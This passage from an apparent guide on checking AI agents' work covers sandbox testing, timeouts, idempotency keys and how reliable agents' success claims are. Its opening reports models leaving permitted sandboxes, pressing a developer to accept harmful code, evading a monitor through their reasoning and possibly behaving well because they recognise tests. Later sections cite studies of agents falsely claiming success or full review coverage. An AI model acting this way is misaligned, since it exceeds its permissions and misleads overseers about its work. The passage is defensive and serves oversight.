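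Under either explanation, an agent may not stop when its sandbox turns out to be open. Its reasoning can also mislead a monitor. A monitoring program that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the instructions, tool calls and results.

Newer models seem to behave better, but how much better is unclear. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result may not show what they would do on a real system.

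A similar doubt applies to tests that followed an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated developer's software project for part of such a test and unsuccessfully pressed the developer to accept harmful code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on the later analyses, says that newer models did far less of this when AISI and Anthropic tested them. Anthropic suggested that better training might be part of the reason. AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

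### Testing the sandbox itself

The person responsible for the agent can guard against both errors by going through the differences one at a time, using the table at the start of this section as a checklist. For each row, the shop writes down what the agent will assume (for example, "the imitation service delivers nothing") and what would happen if that assumption were wrong.

Someone other than the agent then tests each assumption. To check that a sandbox has no internet access, a technician can try to load a page from a server the shop controls, then look for the request in that server's log. The technician should repeat this from every machine the agent can reach. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model reached the internet through the machines it had been told to target, so a test from its starting point alone could have missed the opening. To check the imitation mailing service, the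 shop can submit a message addressed to its own inbox, then check the inbox and the service's settings and log to confirm that nothing went out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, because the configuration may have changed since the last test. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't. The research model began searching elsewhere once its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. XenoSpectrum reports that some instructions in AISI's tests mistakenly put the network needed for the solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs.

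Anthropic recommends instructing an agent "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the second sentence becomes false and may lead the agent to misread what it sees, but the first still applies. Reminders of such limits work best when they are recent. When researchers placed a statement of the permitted scope directly before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of restarts, compared with 40% when three turns came in between. For a long task, the harness should therefore repeat the limits before risky steps, and block forbidden actions itself where it can.

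An agent also needs a working way to stop. In one experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When restarted from the point where it had found its target gone, the model ended the task within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to end its task but couldn't, and testing the stop command before the run would have taken a minute.

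### A small real trial before a large one

After these checks, the shop still does not know whether the real mailing service will accept its key or how many messages the service allows. The shop can learn this only from the real service, preferably through a small action that is easy to undo.

For the price change, the agent can raise the price of a slow-selling product by one cent, confirm that a logged-out visitor sees the new price, and then restore the old one. This tests the real account, the publishing step and the caches together. A customer who orders in between pays a cent too much, which the shop can refund.

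Nobody can unsend an email, so the shop has to limit who receives the trial messages. The first can go to the owner's inbox. The next five can go to customers, with a pause to check the result before the agent sends the rest. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault that did not show up in the sandbox, such as a missing price, spoils every message. If the agent emails all 200 customers at once, the expected number of spoiled messages is 0.05 × 200 = 10. If it stops to check after five, the expected number is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If it emails only the owner, no customer gets a spoiled message, but the trial does not test the customers' records.

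A small trial is more likely to miss faults that affect only some people. The shop can improve its chances of catching them by picking awkward cases, such as the customer with the longest name, the oldest account or an unusual mail provider. A trial of five messages also won't reveal a limit of 100 an hour. The shop has to look up the limit, or have the agent send in batches and stop at the first rejection.

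Unlike sandbox tests, real trials can confuse customers, trigger automatic orders or expose personal data. Even a change that the agent reverses may already have set off something else. The system's owner should approve the trial and specify the account, the records and the limit. Opus 4.7's runs show why the agent should not treat access to a system as this permission. Some actions, such as deleting a whole customer database, have no small version. The shop can rehearse these on a restored backup and have a person approve the real command. If an action is easy to reverse in full, such as changing a single price, a separate trial may not be worth the time because the action is already a small trial.

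The final report should label each result as coming from the sandbox or the real system, so that readers don't confuse the two. After the first trial, the shop's agent might write: "In the sandbox, the imitation service accepted all 20 messages. On the real service, one message reached the owner's inbox at 14:20 with the price $45. No customer has received an email yet."

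## Choosing when to look: lost replies, delays and partial effects

At 14:20, the shop's agent correctly reported that no customer had received an email yet, but the same report could have been false an hour later. A reliable check depends on timing as well as on the right system and vantage point. The agent may look before a change has appeared, and some results, such as a bounced email, may arrive only after the agent has stopped.

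### Why a timeout does not show failure

Suppose the agent submits an email to the mailing service, and the harness returns a timeout error after 30 seconds without a reply. The agent sees the same error whether the request got lost on its way to the service or the service sent the email and only its reply got lost.

A thought experiment called the Two Generals' Problem shows that adding more confirmations does not remove the doubt. Two armies camp on opposite sides of a city and can win only if they attack together. Their generals communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at nine o'clock but cannot know whether the message arrived, and so will not risk attacking alone. The second general sends a confirmation but cannot know whether it arrived. If the first general confirms the confirmation, the first general cannot know whether that message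 arrived either.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange could, and take the shortest one. The enemy might capture the last messenger, so the plan has to work even without the last message. But then a shorter exchange would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

The shop's problem is easier in one respect than the generals' problem. The generals have to act at the same moment and be sure of each other, while the shop only needs the service to send each email once and can confirm this later. The agent can therefore keep asking until a reply gets through, as long as asking again does no harm.

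Looking up the result is safer than sending the request again, but the lookup can come back empty for several reasons. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models respond to timeouts, distinguishes three: the request may have ended without any effect, it may still be running, or it may have worked without the effect being visible yet. The table shows how many emails a customer would eventually receive in each case. An idempotency key is a label sent with a request so that the receiver carries it out only once, even if the request is sent again.

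| What the agent does next | The request ended without effect | The request is still running | The email went out but is not visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again without a key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sends it again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not send it again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu, Liu and Lu count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the first attempt has had no effect and won't have one later. An unjustified retry can still turn out well by luck, so they score the decision separately from its outcome.

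Many agents do not investigate ambiguous replies. In 310 runs of *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a tool gave an ambiguous reply. The agent looked up the relevant state before any retry in 63 of these runs, retried first in 12, and did neither in 235. These counts come from the order of tool calls, so they do not show whether the agent noticed the ambiguity.

### Delayed, partial and conflicting changes

A lookup can miss a change that has already taken effect. In *Eventually Consistent* (2009), Vogels explains why, drawing on his experience as Amazon's chief technology officer. Large services keep copies of their data on several machines so they can keep running when some machines or connections fail. Many of them promise only eventual consistency, which means that if nobody makes further updates, all reads will eventually return the latest value. The inconsistency window is the time between an update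 and the moment when every reader is sure to see it.

Whether a read can miss the update depends on three numbers. N is the number of replicas, W is how many must confirm a write before it counts as complete, and R is how many a read consults. If

W + R > N

then every read includes at least one replica with the new value. This is true of a system with three replicas in which W and R are both 2. If W and R are both 1, a read just after the write may reach a replica that has not received the update. If it picks a replica at random and only one has the new price, it returns the old price two times out of three.

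Some systems guarantee that whoever made a change will always see it, but often only within the same session. The shop's agent may therefore see $45 at once, while a separate checking program, which opens a new session, still gets $40. Soon after the change, a reading of $40 is only weak evidence against the agent's report. Some systems also allow a reader to get an older value after a newer one, so the checking program might see $45 and then $40. One read of the new price therefore does not prove that every later read will return it.

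An action can also only partly take effect. If the agent submits the 200 emails as one batch and the service stops after 100, repeating the batch sends 100 customers a second copy, while treating it as done leaves the other 100 with no email. The check has to return a result for each customer so that the agent can send only the missing emails.

A conflict with another writer calls for a different response. Suppose the owner changes the price to $44 after the agent has read the product record and before it saves $45. A system that compares version numbers will reject the agent's save because the record has changed, while one that doesn't will overwrite the owner's price. In a system with replicas, both saves may succeed at first on different machines. Vogels notes that this can happen if W is less than (N + 1)/2, and that the system then has to merge the results. Amazon's shopping cart worked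 this way when a connection failed, so that customers could keep adding items.

If the agent's check finds $44, the success condition isn't met, but retrying would undo the owner's correction. The agent should ask the owner which price is right before it writes anything.

### Checking before a retry

The procedure of Mansoor and colleagues puts a check between an ambiguous reply and any retry. It takes an action a, a checking program V, an idempotency key k and a maximum number of rounds N:

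1. Carry out a with key k.
2. Read the response. If it is a plain success, return "success". If it is a definite failure, return "failure".
3. If it is ambiguous, wait. The length of the wait depends on the round.
4. Run V on the current state. If the result is True, return "success". If it is False, carry out a again with the same key. If it is Unknown, do nothing yet.
5. Go back to step 2 for the next round. After N rounds, return "failure".

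The wait gives a delayed change time to appear, the check prevents the agent from repeating a change it can see, and the key protects against duplicates when V is wrong.

As written, the last step can report a failure when the action succeeded. Suppose N is 1, the first attempt times out and V returns False. The program carries out the action again, but the loop is now over, so it returns "failure" without reading the second response. It also returns "failure" if V last returned Unknown. An agent that receives a false failure may start the whole action again. One more check at the end would fix this, if the program could also return "unknown".

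Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was the invoice task described earlier. They ran each task at three fault levels, with and without the method, 25 times per combination, for 300 runs. At the high fault level, the probabilities were 35% for a timeout after dispatch, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict. Each operation allowed at most one retry.

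| Task and fault level | Success without checking | Success with checking | Runs with duplicates without checking | Runs with duplicates with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

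Duplicates fell in all six settings, but the samples are small. With 25 runs, the 20% in the third row is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 39%, and the 72% with a true rate from about 52% to 86%. Four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the only significant improvement in success was the one from 64% to 100%.

The comparison probably also makes the method look better than it is, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A capable agent might not do this without those instructions.

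At the high fault level, the agent with the method passed the customer task in all 25 runs, although 5 of them contained duplicates. Those 5 may have passed because the printed success condition, like the one for invoices, does not include a count, so a second welcome message would not make it false.

Some duplicates remained because a check can read out-of-date data. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prevent errors when V reads an old or incomplete state. V then returns False for a change that worked, and the program repeats it. A key should stop the repeat from taking effect, but only if the receiving system supports keys and the repeat uses the same key.

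A separate experiment on the customer task, at the medium fault level, tested whether the retry was needed at all.

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did about as well as the full method. This is plausible if most ambiguous replies follow actions that worked, because retrying then fixes few failures and creates new chances for error. Mansoor and colleagues do not give the number of runs, so the 8-point difference may be due to chance. The two figures in each row add to 100%, which suggests this experiment counted any run with a duplicate as a failure. If so, its definition of success would be stricter than the one in the main comparison.

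The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested a version of the method in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without causing any effect more than once. If the agent caused a duplicate and later reversed it, the run still failed. The method raised the success rate of MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, a weaker Microsoft model, from 59% to 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77% and GPT-6 Sol went from 79% to 78%. These two models usually looked before retrying even without the method.

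### How long to wait before trying again

How long to wait at step 3 depends on how quickly successful changes usually appear. Suppose that 5% of the agent's writes fail. Successful writes become visible after a random delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 seconds. The chance that a successful write is still invisible after t seconds is then e^(−t/2). By Bayes' rule, if the agent looks after t seconds and sees nothing,

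P(the write failed) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−t/2))

| Seconds with nothing visible | Chance that the write failed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 15 | 99% |

An agent that retries after 1 second would repeat a successful write in 92% of such cases. If it waited 10 seconds, it would still do so in 11%.

The right moment to retry depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the write failed, D the cost of a duplicate and M the cost of leaving the action undone. A retry is better than giving up if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × D. With the formula above, this works out to

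t > 2 × ln(19 × D / M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the agent should wait about 6 seconds. If a duplicate is 100 times worse, as it might be for a large payment, it should wait about 15 seconds. Until then, the verdict is "unknown" and the agent should keep checking. If it has to stop early, it should report "unknown" and not repeat the action.

The result depends on both assumptions. The 5% failure rate is for writes in general, but a write that has just timed out is more likely to have failed. If half of all timed-out writes fail, the chance of failure is already 62% after 1 second and 99% after 10. The shop should therefore base its starting figure on past writes that returned the same error.

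Rare long delays matter even more. Suppose successful writes take between 40 seconds and 2 hours to appear, and each doubling of the delay is equally likely, so a write is as likely to take 1 to 2 minutes as 1 to 2 hours. If 5% of writes fail and nothing is visible after an hour, the chance that the write failed is only about 28%. An agent that had seen mostly quick writes could badly underestimate how long to wait.

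### Requests that arrive after the check

Sometimes no amount of checking can tell an agent whether it is safe to resend a request. Li proves this for a request that has timed out but may still be on its way, in a system that does not accept keys. Suppose an agent's rule for handling timeouts always completes the task within time T if the original request never runs. Under that rule, the agent must resend the request by T. If the original does run, but so late that none of its effects are visible before T, the agent sees exactly the same things up to that point, so it still resends the request and the action happens twice. Any rule that avoids this will sometimes leave the task undone.

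In Li's experiments, late requests led to far more duplicate writes than lost replies did. When a write had worked but the reply was lost, six leading models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually looked up the write before trying again. When the request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more before trying again still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the lookup's documented delay, but they counted it from the error, and the request had not yet run at that point.

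Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay and the agent waits that long, plus the time a change takes to become visible, before looking. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds raised the share of fully successful runs from 39% to 99%. With delays between 40 seconds and 2 hours, waiting five minutes gave 67%, and waiting an hour gave 84% but made the average run take 50 simulated minutes. When every write accepted an idempotency key, the share was 92% and the average run took less than a minute.

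A lookup that misses late requests may do harm. When agents had no way to look up a write, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs with a hidden effect and caused duplicates in 13%. When they could look, they caused duplicates in about 30%, because they trusted an empty result. The simulated operator always knew the truth, but a real one might not. A harness can create the same false confidence. When one version included a notice that it would check before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

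The wording of the instruction also matters. Li's tasks ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could have resolved, mostly among the weaker models.

### Making a retry safe

Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. If the agent sets the price to $45 twice, the price is still $45, but if it raises the price by $5 twice, the price ends up at $50 instead of $45. The shop should have the agent set prices rather than raise them where it can, although repeating the action could still overwrite a change the owner has made in between.

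An email needs a key, and the difficulty is deciding when two requests are the same action. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a time bucket:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The bucket is the current time rounded down, for example to the full minute. The program receives the key at the start, so all retries within one run of the procedure share it. But if the procedure returns "failure" and the agent calls the tool again, the key can change. If the first call is at 10:59:55 and the second is at 11:00:05, they fall in different buckets, so the second call gets a new key and the service will send a second email. If buckets last B seconds and the repeat comes d seconds later, where d is no larger than B, the chance of crossing a boundary is d/B. For a repeat after 10 seconds, that is 17% with one-minute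 buckets and 0.3% with one-hour buckets.

Longer buckets cause the opposite error. Suppose a customer orders a mug at 10:05 and an identical one at 10:40. With one-hour buckets, both orders have the same key, so the service ignores the second and returns the result of the first. The agent reports two orders, but the customer gets one mug. No bucket length avoids both errors if intended repeats can come as quickly as retries.

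The key also depends on the email's content and the agent's name. It changes if a language model words the email slightly differently on its second attempt, or if a replacement agent with a different name takes over the task.

*ADF-EA* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents that operate devices, separates an intended action from the attempts to carry it out. Each attempt has its own identifier, but a retry belongs to the same intended action even if the agent has switched tools or providers. An intended repeat counts as a new action. The shop can do the same by writing its list before the agent sends anything, with one key per customer, such as "price-notice-45/customer-017". The two mugs would get the keys "order-1" and "order-2", and none of these keys would depend on the time or the wording.

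The harness should store and attach the key so that the model cannot change it. When agents in Li's experiments repeated a late request with its original key, none of the 432 repeats caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those cases produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate.

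Even the description of a key can mislead a model. Liu, Liu and Lu gave GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and a second, invalid one. The model retried with the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when they called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time.

A key only works if the receiving service supports it, and only under that service's conditions. In the RetryBench tasks, the service requires the repeated request to be identical and stores keys for 24 hours, so a key would not protect an agent that resumes after a weekend. Many services do not accept keys. In Li's simulation, modelled on common industry practice, only 2 of the 11 kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted one. When Li added keys to all of them, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

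Keys also protect against duplicates when the agent hasn't retried. A network may deliver one request twice and return a normal success, so the agent has no reason to check. In Li's tests, this produced duplicates in 74% of runs with the leading models. Software between the agent and the service may also retry failed requests automatically. When Li added this software, the share of fully successful runs fell from 72% to 50%, because it repeated writes before the model saw any error. The shop should turn off automatic retries for any write that has no key.

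### Effects that take days

Some effects take far longer to settle than any agent will wait. If a mail server cannot reach a customer's provider, it may keep trying for days before it sends a failure notice. A customer can dispute a card payment weeks after the shop's records show it as complete. Readers may take months to decide whether they like a new website.

For these effects, silence has the opposite meaning. When a write stays invisible, each passing second makes failure more likely. When no bounce arrives, each passing hour makes success more likely, but at first only slightly. Suppose 5% of the shop's addresses are bad, every bad address eventually causes a bounce, and a quarter of the bounces arrive within ten minutes. If an email has not bounced after ten minutes, the chance that its address is bad has fallen only from 5% to

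(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95) ≈ 3.8%

If none of the 200 emails has bounced by then, the shop should still expect about 8 bad addresses.

A marketing campaign in the AI Village in November 2025 shows what early results can and cannot establish. Agents had two weeks to popularise a daily word puzzle and sent about 120 to 150 emails. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, a summary written by a language model, reports that 6 of 29 emails to technology and gaming contacts bounced, while none of 60 emails to healthcare and wellness programmes did. The agents sensibly paused to check their contacts.

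The difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance. If the 6 bounces had fallen at random among the 89 emails, all of them would have landed in the group of 29 only about once in 1,200 times. But the data cannot support the agents' conclusion that addresses beginning with a specific role, such as "wellness@", are more reliable than general ones such as "contact@", because the groups also differed in industry and in which agent had chosen the addresses. The 60 emails in the group without bounces were not necessarily all seen. Some may have gone to spam folders, and some mail systems discard messages without sending a notice.

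Clicks come closer to what the agents wanted, and the summary reports a rate of 29% for the healthcare emails. But some organisations use security software that automatically opens the links in incoming mail, so a recorded click may not come from a reader. For a time, the agents also couldn't tell which email a visitor had come from, because the web host removed the identifying labels from their links until they changed the form of the address. During that time, a count of zero visits from an email would not have meant that nobody had clicked its link.

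On the last day, the agents found that the game's share button copied a player's results without a link to the game. They fixed it, and about 50 minutes later they saw the first visit through a shared link. They took this as proof that the game could now spread by itself. One visit shows that the link worked, but it could have come from anyone, including someone testing the button. It would have taken weeks to find out whether players would keep sharing the game, but the agents' next goal was to start blogs.

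Visitor counts are also hard to interpret. joost.blog's *What's a visitor in the age of AI?* compares two records of one website over the same 24 hours. The analytics service reported 254 visitors, while the server's logs contained 1,777 visits by bots. Of these, 536 came from AI services that fetch pages on demand, possibly while a person waited for the answer. The site's owner could not decide how many of them to count as visitors.

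Early bounces, like an outright rejection by the mailing service, are reason enough to stop and correct a list. A count of sent emails shows only attempts. AI Digest reports that in an earlier project, the agents emailed more than 50 charities about a tool for finding poverty benefits and received no replies.

### Who looks after the agent has stopped

The agent will not see a bounce that arrives the morning after its run, so someone has to decide beforehand who will look for late results and when. For the shop, the plan could look like this:

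| Effect | When to look | Who looks | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new price is in the official record | Within a minute | The agent | Check again, then retry if it is safe |
| The service has sent one email per customer | When the batch should be finished | The agent, or a scheduled program if the run has ended | Send only the missing emails, with their original keys |
| Emails have bounced | After an hour, a day and a week | A scheduled program that alerts the owner | Correct the address or phone the customer |
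| Customers pay $45 | At the first order and after a week | The owner | Correct the price and review the orders |
| Customers dispute payments | Each month | Whoever keeps the accounts | Check for duplicate charges |

A scheduled program can be simple. It needs the list of customers, the keys and the date of the next check, stored outside the agent's context so that they are still available after the run ends. It should also alert someone if it cannot read the mailbox, because otherwise a broken program looks the same as a week without bounces.

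The agent can help by listing every action whose outcome it does not know, but the plan should not depend on that list. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of those runs, and in 80% of them it both reported completion and listed no uncertain actions. The scheduled program should therefore check all 200 customers, including those whose emails the agent marked as sent.

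In its final report, the agent can then state when each open question will next be checked: "The service accepted all 200 emails by 15:10. Three have bounced so far. I don't know yet whether the other 197 were delivered. The next check is tomorrow at 15:00."

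## How far to trust the agent's own verdict

Checking everything an agent reports takes time, so the shop would like to skip the checks when the report is right. The number it can skip depends on how often the reports are wrong. Several 2026 studies measured this by comparing agents' claims with a record the agents did not write.

### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani collected 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. The agents used models from eight families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compared the final state with the one the task required. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message.

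A message counted as a false success if it contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and no phrase such as "I'm unable to" or "shall I proceed". A message with only phrases of refusal or handover counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither were ambiguous. A person also labelled 200 of the runs by hand, and those labels matched the phrase-based ones in 91.5% of cases.

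| Task area | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failures, and they ranged from 13% false success for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the failed runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

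Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld with older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. There the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes, so the label does not depend on how it words a message. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% were marked "success". The share was highest on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and lowest on the hardest (70.1%).

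The low figure for telecom may be due to the simulated customer, who can also see and change the state. A customer whose phone still has no signal can say so before the agent closes the case. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. But telecom is the only area in the data where the customer has this role, and it had just 15 false successes. It also differs in other ways. For example, its tasks include fixing devices, and a failed repair may more naturally end in a handover to a human, which counts as an honest failure. Advani therefore treats the customer's influence as a hypothesis. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can see the state.

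### What a claim of success is worth

Someone who reads "your refund has been processed" needs to know how many runs that end this way really succeeded. Let s be the share of runs that succeed and f the share of failed runs that the agent reports as successes. If the agent also claims every real success, Bayes' rule gives

P(success | claim) = s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

Without the ambiguous cases, the airline tasks had 1,404 successes, about 177 false successes and about 149 honest failures. So the share of tasks that succeeded (s) is 81%, and the share of failures claimed as successes (f) is 54%. A claim of success is right in 1,404 of about 1,581 cases, or 89%.

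| Task area | Successes | False successes | Chance of success before reading the report | Chance of success given a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | about 177 | 81% | 89% |
| Retail | 3,134 | about 421 | 82% | 88% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 15 | 91% | 99.6% |

In the airline tasks, about one in nine claims of success was false, compared with one in 240 in telecom. If every ambiguous message also counted as a claim of success, the share of true claims would fall to 85% for airline and 97% for telecom.

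The same rate of false success reports makes an agent's claims of success less reliable on harder tasks. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and reports 54% of its failures as successes, its claims of success are right 44% of the time. The AppWorld agents did worse. The two designs that Advani kept reported "success" in 2,014 runs, but only 589 of those (29%) had succeeded. The overall success rate was 24%, so a run marked "success" was only slightly more likely than average to have succeeded.

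Reports of failure were much more reliable. All 454 AppWorld runs with the status "fail" had in fact failed. We can't tell from the tau2-bench data whether reports of failure were as reliable there, because Advani sorted only the failed runs by what the agent said.

### When an agent never admits failure

If an agent reports every failure as a success, f is 1 and the formula reduces to

P(success | claim) = s / (s + 1 − s) = s

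The claim then leaves the chance of success exactly where it was.

One developer's tests of browser agents came close to this case. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted four small tasks 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. After each run, a program compared the page with a success condition the developer had set beforehand and hidden from the agent. Neither agent ended any run by saying it had failed.

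| Task | False successes, Mistral Small | False successes, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a given number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Five of the Mistral runs, all on the deletion task, reached the step limit without a verdict. The agent claimed success in the other 155 and was right in 64 of them (41%). Because it made the same claim in all 155 runs, the claim didn't help distinguish successes from failures. Knowing the task would have helped far more, since every claim about the login was right, but only 1 in 40 about the changing controls was. The shop can likewise learn more from past checked results for the same task than from the agent's latest claim.

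These numbers come from two models and four tasks, and the developer who built the program also ran it and scored the results. Nobody else has repeated the tests. The agents could also report failure in other conditions. When the developer ended the login session partway through a run, in 18 of 20 runs Mistral Small reported that the login page had returned. So f can vary for the same model, and it may be much lower for obvious failures than for subtle ones.

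*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports the same pattern in a longer task. An agent repeatedly edited a sign-up page, and a simulator out of the agent's reach counted how many synthetic users signed up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 30 of them sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen. In the runs where the harness accepted every claim, sign-ups peaked at an average of 95 and fell to about 77 by the end.

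### Failures the agent could have seen

Some false claims are hard for an agent to avoid because nothing on its screen looks wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before the file is saved, and another that edits an image but never exports it. Studying the screenshots more carefully would not reveal either mistake, so someone has to open the saved file.

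In other cases, the agent already has the evidence. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 robot tasks, such as finding a fake coin with a balance or inserting a graphics card. Claude Code ran with Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Reaching the goal did not end an episode, so the agent had to decide when it was done. In simulation, Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by declaring the task complete, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed episodes that way.

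For 23 of the tasks, the researchers gave a fresh judge only the final camera frames that the agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model with an empty context, so that model could interpret the images. The agents made most of their false claims (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex) without looking at the scene again. Assessing such a judge would also require its error rate on real successes, because a judge that always answered "failed" would catch every false claim.

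Bai and colleagues also tried giving the agents more feedback. After each grasp or placement, a program used the robot's sensors to check whether that action had worked. In one version it reported the result to the agent, and in another it also retried failed actions automatically. Each version ran for 60 episodes.

| Version | Success rate | Failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion |
|---|---|---|
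| No check | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Report each failed action | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Report and retry | 66.7% | 75.0% |

The number of false claims hardly changed, although the percentages in the last column suggest steady progress. Those percentages correspond to 14 of 16 failed episodes, 13 of 16 and 15 of 20. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections rescued a failed grasp. The checks agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, so inaccurate checks are probably not the main reason so few corrections worked. If a robot places every domino firmly but too far apart to fall in a row, checking each placement will not reveal the problem.

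In the simulated episodes, Claude Code's claims of completion were right 74% of the time and Codex's 78%, only a little above the agents' success rates of about 70% and 72%. The rates also imply that nearly every successful episode ended in a claim of completion, which supports the assumption behind the tau2-bench calculation, at least for these two agents.

An agent controlling a robot has to interpret an image to notice a failure, but an agent reviewing files only has to know which files it has opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into the models' context. The benchmark, OverclaimBench, counts a file as covered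 if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage and 27.5% did not mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In total, 409 runs falsely claimed a complete review and 366 covered every file. Even if all 366 claimed full coverage, such claims would be right at most 47% of the time.

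Agents that left files unread missed more of the defects the researchers had planted in the files. Those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Coverage improved, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. A main agent that summarises other agents' work may have even less information about what they left out.

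The five scenarios do not represent ordinary work. The researchers made them large and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Rates in studies of real use vary more widely, depending on what each study counts. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 37% of 435 reports from coding sessions contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted only severe cases of misrepresented success and found them in around 2% of 8,600 sessions. Many of the errors in the first study, such as a wrong count of files, were probably too minor to be counted in the second.

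### Asking another model to read the transcript

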